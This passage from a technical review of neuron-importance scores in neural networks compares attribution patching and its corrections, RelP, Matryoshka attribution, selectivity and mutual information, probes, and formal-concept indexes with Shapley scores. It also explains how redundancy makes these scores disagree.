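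Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron* (2019), changes the network's input instead of one activation. The input moves gradually from a blank baseline (α = 0) to the real example (α = 1), and all the neurons' activations change with it:

$$\text{conductance}_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Gradients and conductance can score duplicate neurons differently. Suppose the three-neuron network outputs 40 × min(1, a + b) + 20c, and all three activations equal 1. At that point the gradients for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 20, the same as the single-removal scores. But if the three activations rise together from 0 to 1, a and b each raise the output at a rate of 40 until their sum reaches 1 at the halfway point, and have no effect after that. All three neurons therefore get a conductance of 20.

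These equal the Shapley scores, but the match depends on the path. If the input activated a fully before b, neuron a would get all 40 points and b none. The Shapley score averages over both orders, while conductance uses only the order that the chosen baseline and example produce.

### Better approximations to single removal

Several methods from 2026 keep attribution patching and correct its errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the unit, not to the unit's own function. The curvature of a neuron's own function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network's response (0.04), and a correction that used only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Their method uses the response of the whole network. For a unit with a single activation, it is

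$$m(a_i)-m(a_i')\;\approx\;(a_i-a_i')\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\;-\;\frac12\,(a_i-a_i')^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a_i^2}$$

The second term requires one more backward pass. With it, the estimate in the example with cancelling paths equals the true loss of 2. In the saturation example, the estimate rises only from 0.034 to 0.118, because the curve's slope and curvature are both small there. Zhang and Wang also split the change into several smaller steps and correct each one. With five steps, which take ten backward passes, the estimate for the saturation example rises to 0.87.

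They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five units with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task where GPT-2 had to identify which of two people receives something, five steps cut this error from 18% to 3%. One attention head ranked seventh by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which had underestimated its effect more than fourfold. The basic correction moved it to 12th.

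The method helped much less with factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where the error fell from 52% to 41%, about the same as with integrated gradients. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the error on the GPT-2 task from 22% to 47%, but five steps lowered it to 18%. The improvement was large for attention heads but only 2–7% for neurons measured after their fixed function, which is where most neuron studies measure them. Zhang and Wang attribute the small gain for these neurons to their nearly linear effect on the output.

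An engineer can use the correction term to decide which scores to check. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning. The ratio is 2.5 in the saturation example and infinite in the one with cancelling paths. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the units, which included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. About two-thirds of the flagged estimates were off by half or less, so the ratio is better for choosing what to measure again than for rejecting scores.

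*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that a few units account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each unit's error is similar across prompts within the same task. Its method therefore measures a small number of units exactly on each prompt and adds a learned correction to the estimates for the rest.

All these corrections bring the score closer to activation patching. Even after a perfect correction, a unit with a substitute can still score near zero, because removing it alone does no harm. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) links such redundancy to a failure of gradient scores in small four-layer language models trained to sort or reverse short lists. It warns that researchers who rely on gradients may overlook the components responsible for generalisation, which it tested on longer lists than those used in training.

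### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching (RelP) changes the backward pass by replacing each nonlinear step in the network with a linear one that gives the same output for the current input. For example, Llama's neurons use the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the slope becomes the function's output divided by its input. This is the average slope between zero and x rather than the slope at x. The same method would give the full 0.993 in the saturation example.

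Arora, Wu and colleagues tested RelP on sentences where Llama 3.1 8B must predict a singular or plural verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and held all the others at their means. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. But RelP also treats each head's attention shares as constants, so its scores leave out a neuron's effect on where later heads attend.

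A method designed for one purpose can also do poorly at another. GIM, another method that alters the backward pass, was designed to find important connections between units. But when Zhang and Wang used it to score individual attention heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, present a method of that name that learns the ranking by trial and error. Each unit starts with a score $s_i$ of zero. At every training step, the method picks a random number k of units to keep and calculates how far to leave each unit on:

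$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i=k$$

The constant $c_k$ makes the values $\alpha_i$ add up to $k$. A unit with $\alpha_i=1$ keeps its activation, a unit with $\alpha_i=0$ gets its activation from a matched input, and values in between mix the two. The method then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original answer. Units that help most when few others keep their activations get the highest scores.

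This resembles the Shapley score in that k is equally likely to take any value, so every coalition size gets about the same weight. But the Shapley formula averages over all coalitions of a given size, while this method looks for the best one. In the three-neuron game, the best single neuron to keep is one of the duplicates, and the best pair is one duplicate plus c. The ideal ranking therefore puts one duplicate first, c second and the other duplicate last, although all three have the same Shapley score. This order would help an engineer who wanted to keep only part of the network, but it doesn't divide credit fairly.

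Matryoshka attribution now leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks methods by how well the units or connections they choose preserve a model's behaviour. It scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. Arora, Acharya and colleagues, who developed the method, criticise the benchmark's main measure because it gives most weight to large sets of units, so that even a random ranking scores about 0.25, and because it can give a set a higher score for exaggerating the model's preference. They therefore added a second measure that gives more weight to small sets. On this measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the kind of unit.

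### Class preference

The scores so far concern a unit's effect on the output, or at least its size. Others measure how closely a unit's activity goes with a class or some other label. The class selectivity index compares the unit's mean activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean activation on all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{class selectivity}_i=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

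If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit that is equally active on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. It can miss a unit that identifies a class by being inactive on it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on zebras and 9 on each of nine other classes. Its mean activation is 9 on any one of its most active classes and 8 across the rest, so its selectivity is only 1/17, or about 0.06, even though its activation shows perfectly whether a picture is of a zebra.

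Mutual information would detect this neuron. It measures how much knowing the activation a reduces uncertainty about the label y:

$$I(a;y)=\sum_{a,y}p(a,y)\,\log\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) rescale the mutual information between a neuron's activation and a concept label to run from 0 to 1, and call it the neuron's saliency for that concept. Saliency is zero when the activation and the label are independent. They define selectivity as the neuron's saliency for one concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts tested.

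This version of selectivity depends on the list of concepts. A neuron with a saliency of 0.3 for one concept and 0.1 for another has a selectivity of 0.75 for the first. If the researcher adds eight more concepts with a saliency of 0.1 each, that selectivity drops to 0.25, although the neuron hasn't changed. The effect appeared when Knauer and colleagues studied TabPFN, a network for data in tables, using hospital emergency records. Selectivity was higher for their 24 broad categories of diagnosis than for their several hundred narrower ones because there were fewer broad categories.

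A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from a network's activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label calculates

$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}=b+\sum_i w_i a_i$$

and the size of the weight $w_i$ serves as the score of unit i. Unlike selectivity and mutual information, a probe weight depends on the other units, because the probe fits all the weights together. That creates a problem with duplicates. If a and b always have the same activation, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. A probe that penalises large squared weights divides the sum equally between them, whereas a probe limited to a few neurons will use one and leave out the other. Knauer and colleagues found that such sparse probes missed the neurons with the highest selectivity.

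These three scores don't show whether the network uses the information, because the researcher chooses the label and, for a probe, also trains the classifier.

### Neurons that stand for formal concepts

An interestingness index can rate a neuron only if the neuron stands for a known pattern in the data, and some researchers build networks in which this is so. The patterns come from formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for finding groups in a table of objects and attributes. Here is a small example:

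| Animal | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Flies | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | × | × | × | |
| Eagle | × | × | × | |
| Duck | × | × | × | × |
| Penguin | × | × | | × |
| Trout | × | | | × |
| Bat | | | × | |

A formal concept is a pair (A, B), where A contains exactly the objects that have all the attributes in B, and B contains exactly the attributes that all the objects in A share. A is the concept's extent and B is its intent. The sparrow, eagle, duck and penguin form a concept with the intent "lays eggs, has feathers". "Has feathers" is not an intent by itself, because every feathered animal in the table also lays eggs.

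Adding an attribute to the intent gives a more specific concept with a smaller extent. The concepts ordered in this way form a concept lattice. This table has eight concepts, but the number can grow exponentially with the size of the table, as Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016) explain in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*. Anyone using the concepts therefore has to select some of them.

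In *Training Neural Networks Based on Formal Concepts*, Kuznetsov and Zueva (2024) turn selected concepts into a network. The input neurons represent attributes, the hidden neurons concepts, and the output neurons classes. Ordinary training then sets the weights. They use a variant of formal concepts in which an object belongs to a concept if it has at least one of the concept's attributes, rather than all of them.

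This variant suits neurons better, because a neuron adds up its inputs and can become active when only some of them are on. In a network with ordinary concepts, the neuron for "lays eggs, has feathers, flies" might respond to a penguin, even though penguins don't fly. A concept neuron's name therefore describes how the designer placed it in the network, and may not match its behaviour after training.

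### Support, stability and Δ-stability

Support is the number of objects in the extent, or their share of all objects. The concept "lays eggs, has feathers" has a support of 4 out of 6. If its neuron's activation were 1 for these four animals and 0 for the other two, the neuron's mean activation would also be 4/6. So support and mean activation have much the same weakness, because a pattern can be common without being useful.

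Stability measures how much a concept depends on the particular objects in the data. It is the share of all subsets of the extent that have exactly the intent B in common:

$$\text{stability}(A,B)=\frac{|\{C\subseteq A : C'=B\}|}{2^{|A|}}$$

where C′ is the set of attributes that all the objects in C share. The four birds have 16 subsets. To have only eggs and feathers in common, a subset must include the penguin, which doesn't fly, and at least one bird that doesn't swim, the sparrow or the eagle. Six subsets meet both conditions, so the stability is 6/16, or 0.375.

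Kuznetsov and Makhalova treat stability as a measure of overfitting, the extent to which a pattern reflects chance features of the sample. Some evidence supports this reading. In *Scalable Estimates of Concept Stability*, Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli (2014) found that concepts with high stability in one sample tended to have high stability in other samples from the same population.

Exact stability takes too much computation for large tables, so researchers often use Δ-stability instead. Kuznetsov and Zueva (2026), in *Interpretable GNN with Stable Concepts as Neurons*, describe it informally as the smallest number of objects one has to delete from the extent to make the intent more precise. Formally, it is the gap between the size of the extent and the size of the largest extent inside it:

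$$\Delta(A,B)=\min_{(C,D)\,:\,C\subset A}\bigl(|A|-|C|\bigr)$$

where (C, D) ranges over the more specific concepts. For "lays eggs, has feathers", these are the concept that adds "flies", with three birds, the one that adds "swims", with two, and the one that adds both, with only the duck. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, so the Δ-stability is 1. Without the penguin, all the remaining birds would fly and the intent would gain an attribute.

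Δ-stability also gives an upper limit on stability, $1-2^{-\Delta}$. For this concept the limit is 0.5, and the true value is 0.375. A concept's Δ-stability can't exceed the number of objects in its extent, so the index tends to favour common patterns. Kuznetsov and Makhalova note that some interesting concepts with few objects usually have low stability. A neuron for a rare disease could rank near the bottom even if it is essential for diagnosing that disease.

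### Indexes that use class labels

Support and both kinds of stability are the same whatever the network has to classify. Other indexes treat a concept as a simple classifier that answers "yes" for the objects in its extent. Precision is the share of these objects that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the extent covers. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

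Two concepts from the table of animals are enough to show how far these indexes can diverge:

| Index | Lays eggs, has feathers | Lays eggs, has feathers, flies |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Stability | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Δ-stability | 1 | 2 |
| Precision for birds | 1 | 1 |
| F1 for birds | 1 | 0.86 |
| F1 for mammals | 0 | 0 |

The first concept has more support and picks out the birds perfectly, but the second is more stable because removing any single bird leaves its intent unchanged. Neither concept identifies any mammals, and no index could show this without using labels.

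Kuznetsov and Zueva use both kinds of index to build their 2024 network. They first keep the concepts with high Δ-stability, then choose the ten with the best F1 or accuracy. In *Interestingness indices for building neural networks based on concept lattices* (2024), they report that the selection of concepts has a key effect on how well such a network performs.

Even F1 rates each concept separately. Two concepts that cover the same birds except for one would both get high scores, although a network that has one concept might gain almost nothing from the other. All of these indexes can also be calculated before training, so they can't reflect the weights the network learns.

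The table below compares the scores with one another and with the Shapley score. Scores that measure an effect on the output use labels only if their measure of performance requires correct answers, as accuracy does.

| Score | Uses labels? | Intervenes on the network? | Takes account of other units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | No | No | No |
| Mean activation | No | No | No |
| Single removal, activation patching | If the performance measure does | Yes, on one unit | Only with all others on |
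| Solo score | If the performance measure does | Yes, on all units but one | Only with all others off |
| Gradient × activation, attribution patching | If the output measure does | No, it predicts the effect of an intervention | Only at their current activations |
| Integrated gradients for one unit | If the output measure does | Yes, it varies one activation | Only at their current activations |
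| Conductance | If the output measure does | No, it varies the input | Yes, along one path |
| RelP | If the output measure does | No, it changes only the backward pass | Only at their current activations |
| Matryoshka attribution | If the training target does | Yes, on many sets of units | Yes, it looks for the best sets |
| Class selectivity index | Yes | No | No |
| Mutual information | Yes | No | No |
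| Probe weight | Yes | No | Yes, through correlations |
| Support, stability, Δ-stability | No | No | No |
| Precision, F1 | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley score | If the performance measure does | Yes, on many coalitions | Yes, averaged over all coalitions |

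## How closely do the scores agree when they are compared?

Agreement between Shapley scores and other measures ranges from almost none to identical lists of top units. Few studies have compared them directly. Most of these used small networks, and they measured agreement in different ways. The same agreement value can be strong or weak evidence that the measures agree, depending on the number of units and how noisy the scores are.

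### Rank correlation

Rank correlation compares two complete rankings. The usual version is Spearman's ρ. If $d_i$ is the difference between unit i's positions in the two rankings of n units, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose Shapley scores rank five neurons in the order A, B, C, D, E, and weight size ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four neurons differ by one place, so ρ is 0.8. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, compares the order of each pair of neurons. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two are reversed, so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line. A few neurons with very high scores can determine most of its value.

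Rank correlation (ρ) gives every unit the same weight, which is a problem when few units matter. If two methods pick the same 50 units as the most important of 1,000, but order the units within each group in unrelated ways, ρ is only 0.14. In Inception-v3, the order of the thousands of filters in the middle is mostly noise, so ρ could be low even if two methods agree fully about the top filters.

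### Overlap between top lists

Top-k overlap avoids this problem by comparing only the first k units of each ranking. Two random lists of k units from the same n units share k²/n units on average. Lists of 50 from 1,000 units share 2.5 on average, and about one random pair in a hundred shares seven or more. Lists of five from a layer of ten units also share 2.5 on average, which is half of each list.

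Some authors divide the number of shared units by the number that appear on either list, which gives a lower figure called intersection over union. If two lists of 50 share 25 units, half of each list is shared, but the lists contain 75 different units between them, so the intersection over union is one third.

The result also depends on k. If two methods agree only on the ten most important units, a top-10 comparison shows perfect agreement and a top-100 comparison shows very little.

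### The ceiling set by noise

Noise in the scores lowers the correlation between them, even if the true values agree perfectly. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation across units that comes from real differences between them. One can estimate it by computing the score twice, from separate samples of orderings or test examples, and correlating the two sets of results. If two scores have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ and their errors are unrelated, then

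$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then suggest a true correlation of about 0.5 / 0.73, or 0.68. This formula is for Pearson's correlation, but it is also a reasonable guide for rank correlations.

Sampling more orderings raises the ceiling on agreement if the noise in a Shapley score comes from that sampling. Four times as many orderings will cut the noise variance to a quarter, which raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.86 and the ceiling from 0.73 to 0.88.

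The errors in two scores can be correlated. If a researcher computes both scores on the same small batch of images, a neuron that happens to matter more for those images than for most others will look important on both, and the scores will seem to agree more than they should.

Variation between Shapley estimates also limits how much their top lists can overlap with those of other scores. If two separate Shapley estimates for the same network share only 35 of their top 50 units, an overlap of 30 with another score is close to the highest that could be expected.

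### Learned importance switches

The closest published match with Shapley scores comes from a method that trains a switch for each unit, a number that multiplies the unit's total before the fixed function is applied. The switches in a layer are never negative and add up to one, so a higher value for one unit leaves less for the others. Adamczewski and Park froze the weights of a trained network and adjusted only the switches, one layer at a time, so that the network predicted its data well. They then compared the units with the highest switches to those with the highest Shapley scores.

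The comparison used two small image classifiers with the same layout, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). The table shows how many units appear on both lists.

| Layer | Length of each list | Shared by chance | Shared, digits | Shared, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional (10 units) | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second convolutional (20 units) | 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 2 |
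| First fully connected (100 units) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Second fully connected (25 units) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The lists share 28 of a possible 50 units, compared with 11.5 expected by chance, but the agreement varies by layer. Chance would produce at least four matches in the 20-unit layer about once in 200 tries, and at least five in the 100-unit layer about once in 1,500. It would produce at least three matches in the 10-unit layer half the time.

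Adamczewski and Park highlight the last layer of the clothing network, where all five units match, and put the probability of this at 6 in 100,000. The correct figure for five units out of 25 is about 2 in 100,000. But they also report that every unit numbered above 9 in this layer scored very low on both measures. That leaves ten candidates, numbered 0 to 9 like the ten classes, which suggests that the layer may be the network's output, with 15 of its outputs unused. Two random lists of five from ten candidates match completely once in 252 tries, and share 2.5 units on average. By this standard, the two matches in the digit network are no better than chance. Both methods could tell the working units from the idle ones in that network, but they did not agree on which working units mattered most.

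Adamczewski and Park conclude that some units are inherently more important than others, whichever method ranks them. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because both methods are designed to find the units that the same frozen network needs to predict well. The two could agree with each other and still disagree with a measure such as weight size or mean activation. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may be noise, at least in the 100-unit layer, where the Shapley scores were estimated from a sample.

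### Weight size

Dixit and colleagues found that the agreement between weight size and Shapley scores depends on how the network was trained. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with a single hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. Some were trained with regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many weights to nearly zero, while L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares. For each setting they trained ten networks, all with an accuracy above 90%, and correlated each neuron's Shapley score for accuracy with the average absolute value of its incoming and outgoing weights.

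Without regularisation, the correlation was near zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task needs, and rose in larger networks. With regularisation, especially L1, the correlation was high at every size.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that in a network with no spare neurons, every neuron contributes, so weight size is a poor indicator of which neurons contribute more. In larger networks, a few neurons can come to dominate and acquire larger weights, and regularisation strengthens this tendency by shrinking unneeded weights.

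Regularisation may also make weight size more meaningful. In a ReLU network, a neuron with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function as one with two weights of 2. Without a penalty, the loss is the same for both. The L2 penalty is 17 for the first and 8 for the second, and the L1 penalty is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Both penalties favour the balanced version, so neurons that compute the same function end up with more similar weights.

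The high correlation with L1 is weak evidence that the two measures agree on which neurons matter most, because most neurons in the regularised networks did nothing useful. In networks of 200 neurons, Dixit and colleagues could remove the 160 with the lowest Shapley scores without any loss of accuracy. If both measures gave these 160 neurons a score of exactly zero and ranked the 40 working neurons in unrelated orders, the rank correlation over all 200 would still be 0.98. To find out whether weight size can rank the working neurons, one would have to recalculate the correlation without the idle ones.

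The near-zero result has a similar problem. Contributions were spread more evenly in the unregularised networks, so the true differences between neurons were smaller. The same amount of sampling noise therefore makes the Shapley scores less reliable and lowers the highest correlation they could have with weight size. Comparing two independent sets of Shapley estimates for the 50-neuron networks would show how much of the gap is due to noise. If the two sets correlated at 0.9, noise could not explain a correlation near zero between Shapley scores and weight size.

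Weight size also gives the same ranking for every task, while Shapley scores depend on the task. Dixit and colleagues found that in the first six layers of the language model Mixtral, the experts' Shapley scores correlated highly across arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. In the later layers, the correlations stayed high within each area but fell sharply between areas. No fixed ranking can agree closely with two Shapley rankings that disagree with each other. If the two have a correlation of 0.3, like the two sets of scores for Inception-v3's filters, a single ranking can have a correlation of at most √((1 + 0.3)/2), or 0.81, with both.

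### Activity over time

Activity is an even less dependable guide to contribution than weight size in the one network where Fakhar and colleagues compared them in detail, the 36-unit network that predicts a chaotic series of numbers. They used the predicted series itself as the value function, which gave each unit a Shapley score for every time step and let them correlate the unit's activity with its contribution over time.

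Activity was not a good indicator of contribution, although they had expected it to be one even after the later steps of the network distorted it. The correlation between activity and contribution was positive for some units, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. Three units with very similar activity had quite different contributions. One unit contributed a lot although its activity only ranged from −0.0003 to 0.007.

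The weights connecting the units to the output explain part of the disagreement. The unit with the largest output weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contribution, and the unit with the smallest output weight had the reverse. The pattern held when Fakhar and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with different random starting points. Because the output adds up each unit's activity times its output weight, a negative weight would also tend to produce a negative correlation. One could remove this part of the disagreement by multiplying each unit's activity by its output weight. The rest comes from interactions between units, because silencing one unit changes what the others do.

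However, a correlation over time does not measure whether two rankings agree. Fakhar and colleagues also tried an artificial example in which a single neuron added up 30 waves and doubled the total. Each wave's contribution was exactly twice the wave, so the two correlated perfectly. If the neuron had doubled some waves and halved others, every correlation would still have been perfect, but the largest waves would not necessarily have made the largest contributions.

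### Neurons chosen by pruning

Pruning deletes neurons that a network can do without. Some researchers use it to explain a network's response to a single image, by looking for the smallest set of neurons that gives the same response when all the others are off. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, compared sets chosen this way with the neurons that contribute most to the response. They ran VGG-16, an image classifier, on 1,000 photographs and kept 10% of the neurons.

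Many of the neurons that pruning kept had been inactive in the intact network and became active only after other neurons were deleted. They made up about 69% of the neurons kept by one pruning method. Khakzar and colleagues designed this method to go wrong by deleting the least relevant active neuron at each step and sparing the inactive ones. They argued that a search can meet the goal of pruning and still select neurons that had no part in the original response. The other method, from earlier research, gives every neuron an adjustable gate. When all gates started fully open, about 8% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the intact network. Its selection matched the originally active neurons less closely when the gates started at random values.

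The contribution scores were gradient approximations, not Shapley scores from sampled coalitions. One was the absolute value of gradient times activation, and the other was integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Both are zero for an inactive neuron, so a list of the top-scoring neurons would include one only if there were too few active neurons to fill the list. A list chosen by contribution could therefore include at most 31% of the neurons on an equally long list from the first pruning method, and at most 92% of those from the second.

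Khakzar and colleagues prove that an inactive neuron's Shapley score is also zero, but their proof covers a game within a single layer, with zero ablation. In that game, switching off a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing, whichever other neurons in the layer are on. If the game includes the whole network, some coalitions leave out neurons in earlier layers. This can activate the neuron, as pruning did, and the neuron can then get a nonzero score. Shapley scores computed over the whole network might therefore disagree less with pruning.

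Pruning finds neurons that can together produce a response, while contribution scores find neurons that took part in producing it. Khakzar and colleagues illustrated the difference with a picture of figs. They restricted the network to the neurons each method selected and generated an image to maximise its response. The image showed figs when the neurons were chosen by contribution, but looked like noise when they were chosen by pruning, unless the gates had started fully open.

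The two contribution scores did not fully agree either. Their selections overlapped more in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

### Concept neurons in language models

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement of "over 60%", but it did not include a Shapley score. The study compared six ways to find the neurons that represent a concept, such as a part of speech, in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Each model has 12 layers of 768 neurons. Fan and colleagues compared the top 10 to 50 neurons instead of using rank correlation, because the order of neurons unrelated to a concept is mostly noise.

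None of the six methods switches a neuron off or measures its effect on the model's output:

- Probeless takes the difference between a neuron's mean activation on words that belong to the concept and on words that do not.
- IoU measures how far the words that activate a neuron strongly coincide with the words that belong to the concept.
- Lasso, Ridge and ElasticNet train linear probes and rank neurons by the size of their weights. Lasso uses an L1 penalty, Ridge an L2 penalty, and ElasticNet both.
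- The Gaussian method fits a statistical model of all the activations, then adds neurons one at a time, choosing the one that most improves its predictions.

The highest overlap in BERT was 66%, between Probeless and ElasticNet. Fan and colleagues define overlap as intersection over union, so two lists of 50 neurons with this overlap would share about 40. Random lists overlapped by less than 3%. ElasticNet and Lasso overlapped by 64%, which is not surprising because the two probes differ only in one penalty. The overlap between Probeless and ElasticNet is better evidence that different methods agree, because Probeless scores each neuron separately and trains no classifier.

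Most pairs agreed much less than the best pairs. Ridge overlapped with the other methods by at most 29%. Probeless and IoU, which both work directly from activations, overlapped by at most 30% in the last layer. The average overlap over all pairs of methods in BERT was about 20%, roughly ten times the chance level.

Agreement also depended on the layer. Fan and colleagues scored each method by how well the neurons it chose matched a combined vote of the other five methods. From the middle layer of BERT to the last, ElasticNet's score fell from 0.54 to 0.39, while Probeless's fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. The researchers think the last layer is harder for the methods because its neurons are strongly correlated.

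Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that the chosen neurons are the right ones, partly because there is no list of correct neurons to check against. They acknowledge that several similar methods could form a "lobby", agreeing with each other and making a better method look worse. A Shapley score could agree poorly with the other methods even if it were accurate, because it measures how much a neuron contributes to performance, while they measure what the neuron represents.

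### Shapley scores for a probe

Some researchers do apply Shapley scores to concept neurons, but they usually score each neuron's contribution to a probe rather than to the network. In this setting several scores must agree. If the value function is a linear probe's weighted sum of activations, and a silenced neuron keeps its mean activation $\bar a_i$, neuron i's Shapley score for one input is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(a_i-\bar a_i)$$

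A neuron in a linear probe adds the same amount to every coalition, so its single-removal score and solo score equal its Shapley score. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that gradient times input and integrated gradients also give the same result when the activations are centred on their means. The paper chose one neuron per concept in this way, as a baseline for its search for interpretable neurons. The scores agree because the probe is linear, and this agreement does not carry over to the network that produced the activations.

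The formula also shows why ranking neurons by weight alone can give a different order. A neuron with a weight of 5 whose activation typically varies by 1 changes the probe's sum by 5, while a neuron with a weight of 1 whose activation typically varies by 10 changes it by 10. The second neuron therefore has the higher average absolute Shapley score, even though its weight is smaller.

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) selected 20 neurons from one layer of the image classifier VGG-19 by a Shapley-style score, 20 by the absolute size of a probe's weights, and 20 at random. They then trained new probes on each selection to locate people, birds, animals and objects in general in photographs. The probes trained on the neurons chosen by the Shapley-style score performed best. Wang and colleagues did not report how many neurons the selections had in common. The selections could have overlapped heavily,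 since a few useful neurons could account for the better result.

The paper explains the result by arguing that scoring neurons by probe weight assumes they are independent. That isn't quite right, because training fits all the weights together. However, the weights don't reflect how much each neuron's activation varies, which could account for some of the difference. The paper's score also differs from the standard one because it takes absolute values before averaging over image regions, so a neuron that mostly worsens the probe's predictions can still rank highly.

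### Interestingness indexes

No published study appears to compare Shapley scores with interestingness indexes neuron by neuron. Redundancy and weak class targeting are plausible reasons for the two to disagree, but nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

The most closely related studies address different questions. Kuznetsov and Makhalova compare the indexes with one another for selecting interesting concepts, approximating indexes that take too long to compute, and handling noisy data. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (2021) combines Shapley values with stability, but the players in its game are the attributes in a concept's intent, such as "has feathers". Their scores measure how much each attribute contributes to the concept's stability, not how much a neuron that stands for the concept would contribute to a classifier.

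The closest comparison is by Kuznetsov and Zueva. For each combination of three datasets and four ways of grouping the attributes, they built one network from concepts chosen by F1 and another from concepts chosen by accuracy, then compared the F1 of the whole networks. In the twelve comparisons, choosing by accuracy gave the better network six times, choosing by F1 did so five times, and one was a tie. The largest difference in F1 was 0.07.

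Performance can be similar even when the two indexes lead to different concepts, because different sets of neurons can work equally well. Similar performance also does not show how much each neuron contributed. The small differences are consistent with Zueva and Kuznetsov's finding that the choice of concepts matters, because F1 and accuracy both measure how well a concept predicts the class, and a less similar pair of indexes could lead to larger differences.

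The missing comparison would need little computation. A network with ten concept neurons has 1,024 coalitions, so one could calculate Shapley scores exactly, without noise from sampling orderings, and compare them with each concept's support, Δ-stability and F1. The comparison would need more than one network, because with ten neurons, unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty.

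## How does redundancy make the scores disagree?

Two units are redundant to the extent that one can replace the other. Redundancy makes the solo score, the Shapley score and the single-removal score disagree even if all three are exact and use the same value function. The table compares the three scores for the duplicates a and b and the independent neuron c, in the three-neuron game and in two variations of it.

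| Unit | Solo score | Shapley score | Single-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, one of two copies | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| One of four copies | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| d or e, which work only together | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| c, independent | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The solo score ranks the duplicates above c, the single-removal score ranks them below c, and the Shapley score ranks all three neurons equally. The Shapley scores tie only when there are two copies, because the copies split 40 points equally among themselves. With four copies, each scores 10, so neuron a gets half of c's score even though a works exactly as before.

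Neurons that only work together show the reverse pattern. Neurons d and e add 40 points when both are on and nothing otherwise, so each has a solo score of 0, but removing either loses all 40 points. Neurons a and d both have a Shapley score of 20, although an engineer could safely delete a but not d.

### Splitting performance into interactions

These cases follow from one general formula. Any value function can be split into terms m(T), one for each group of units T, so that a coalition's performance is the sum of the terms for all the groups inside it:

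$$v(S)-v(\varnothing)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S}m(T)$$

The terms come from working upwards from the smallest groups. For a single unit, m({i}) is its solo score. For a pair, m({i, j}) is what the two add together minus their solo scores, and for a larger group it is whatever the smaller groups inside it leave unexplained. In one line,

$$m(T)=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,v(A)$$

The duplicates a and b have m({a}) = m({b}) = 40 and m({a, b}) = −40, because the second copy adds nothing. Neuron c has m({c}) = 20, and every other term containing c is zero. For d and e, the only nonzero term is m({d, e}) = 40.

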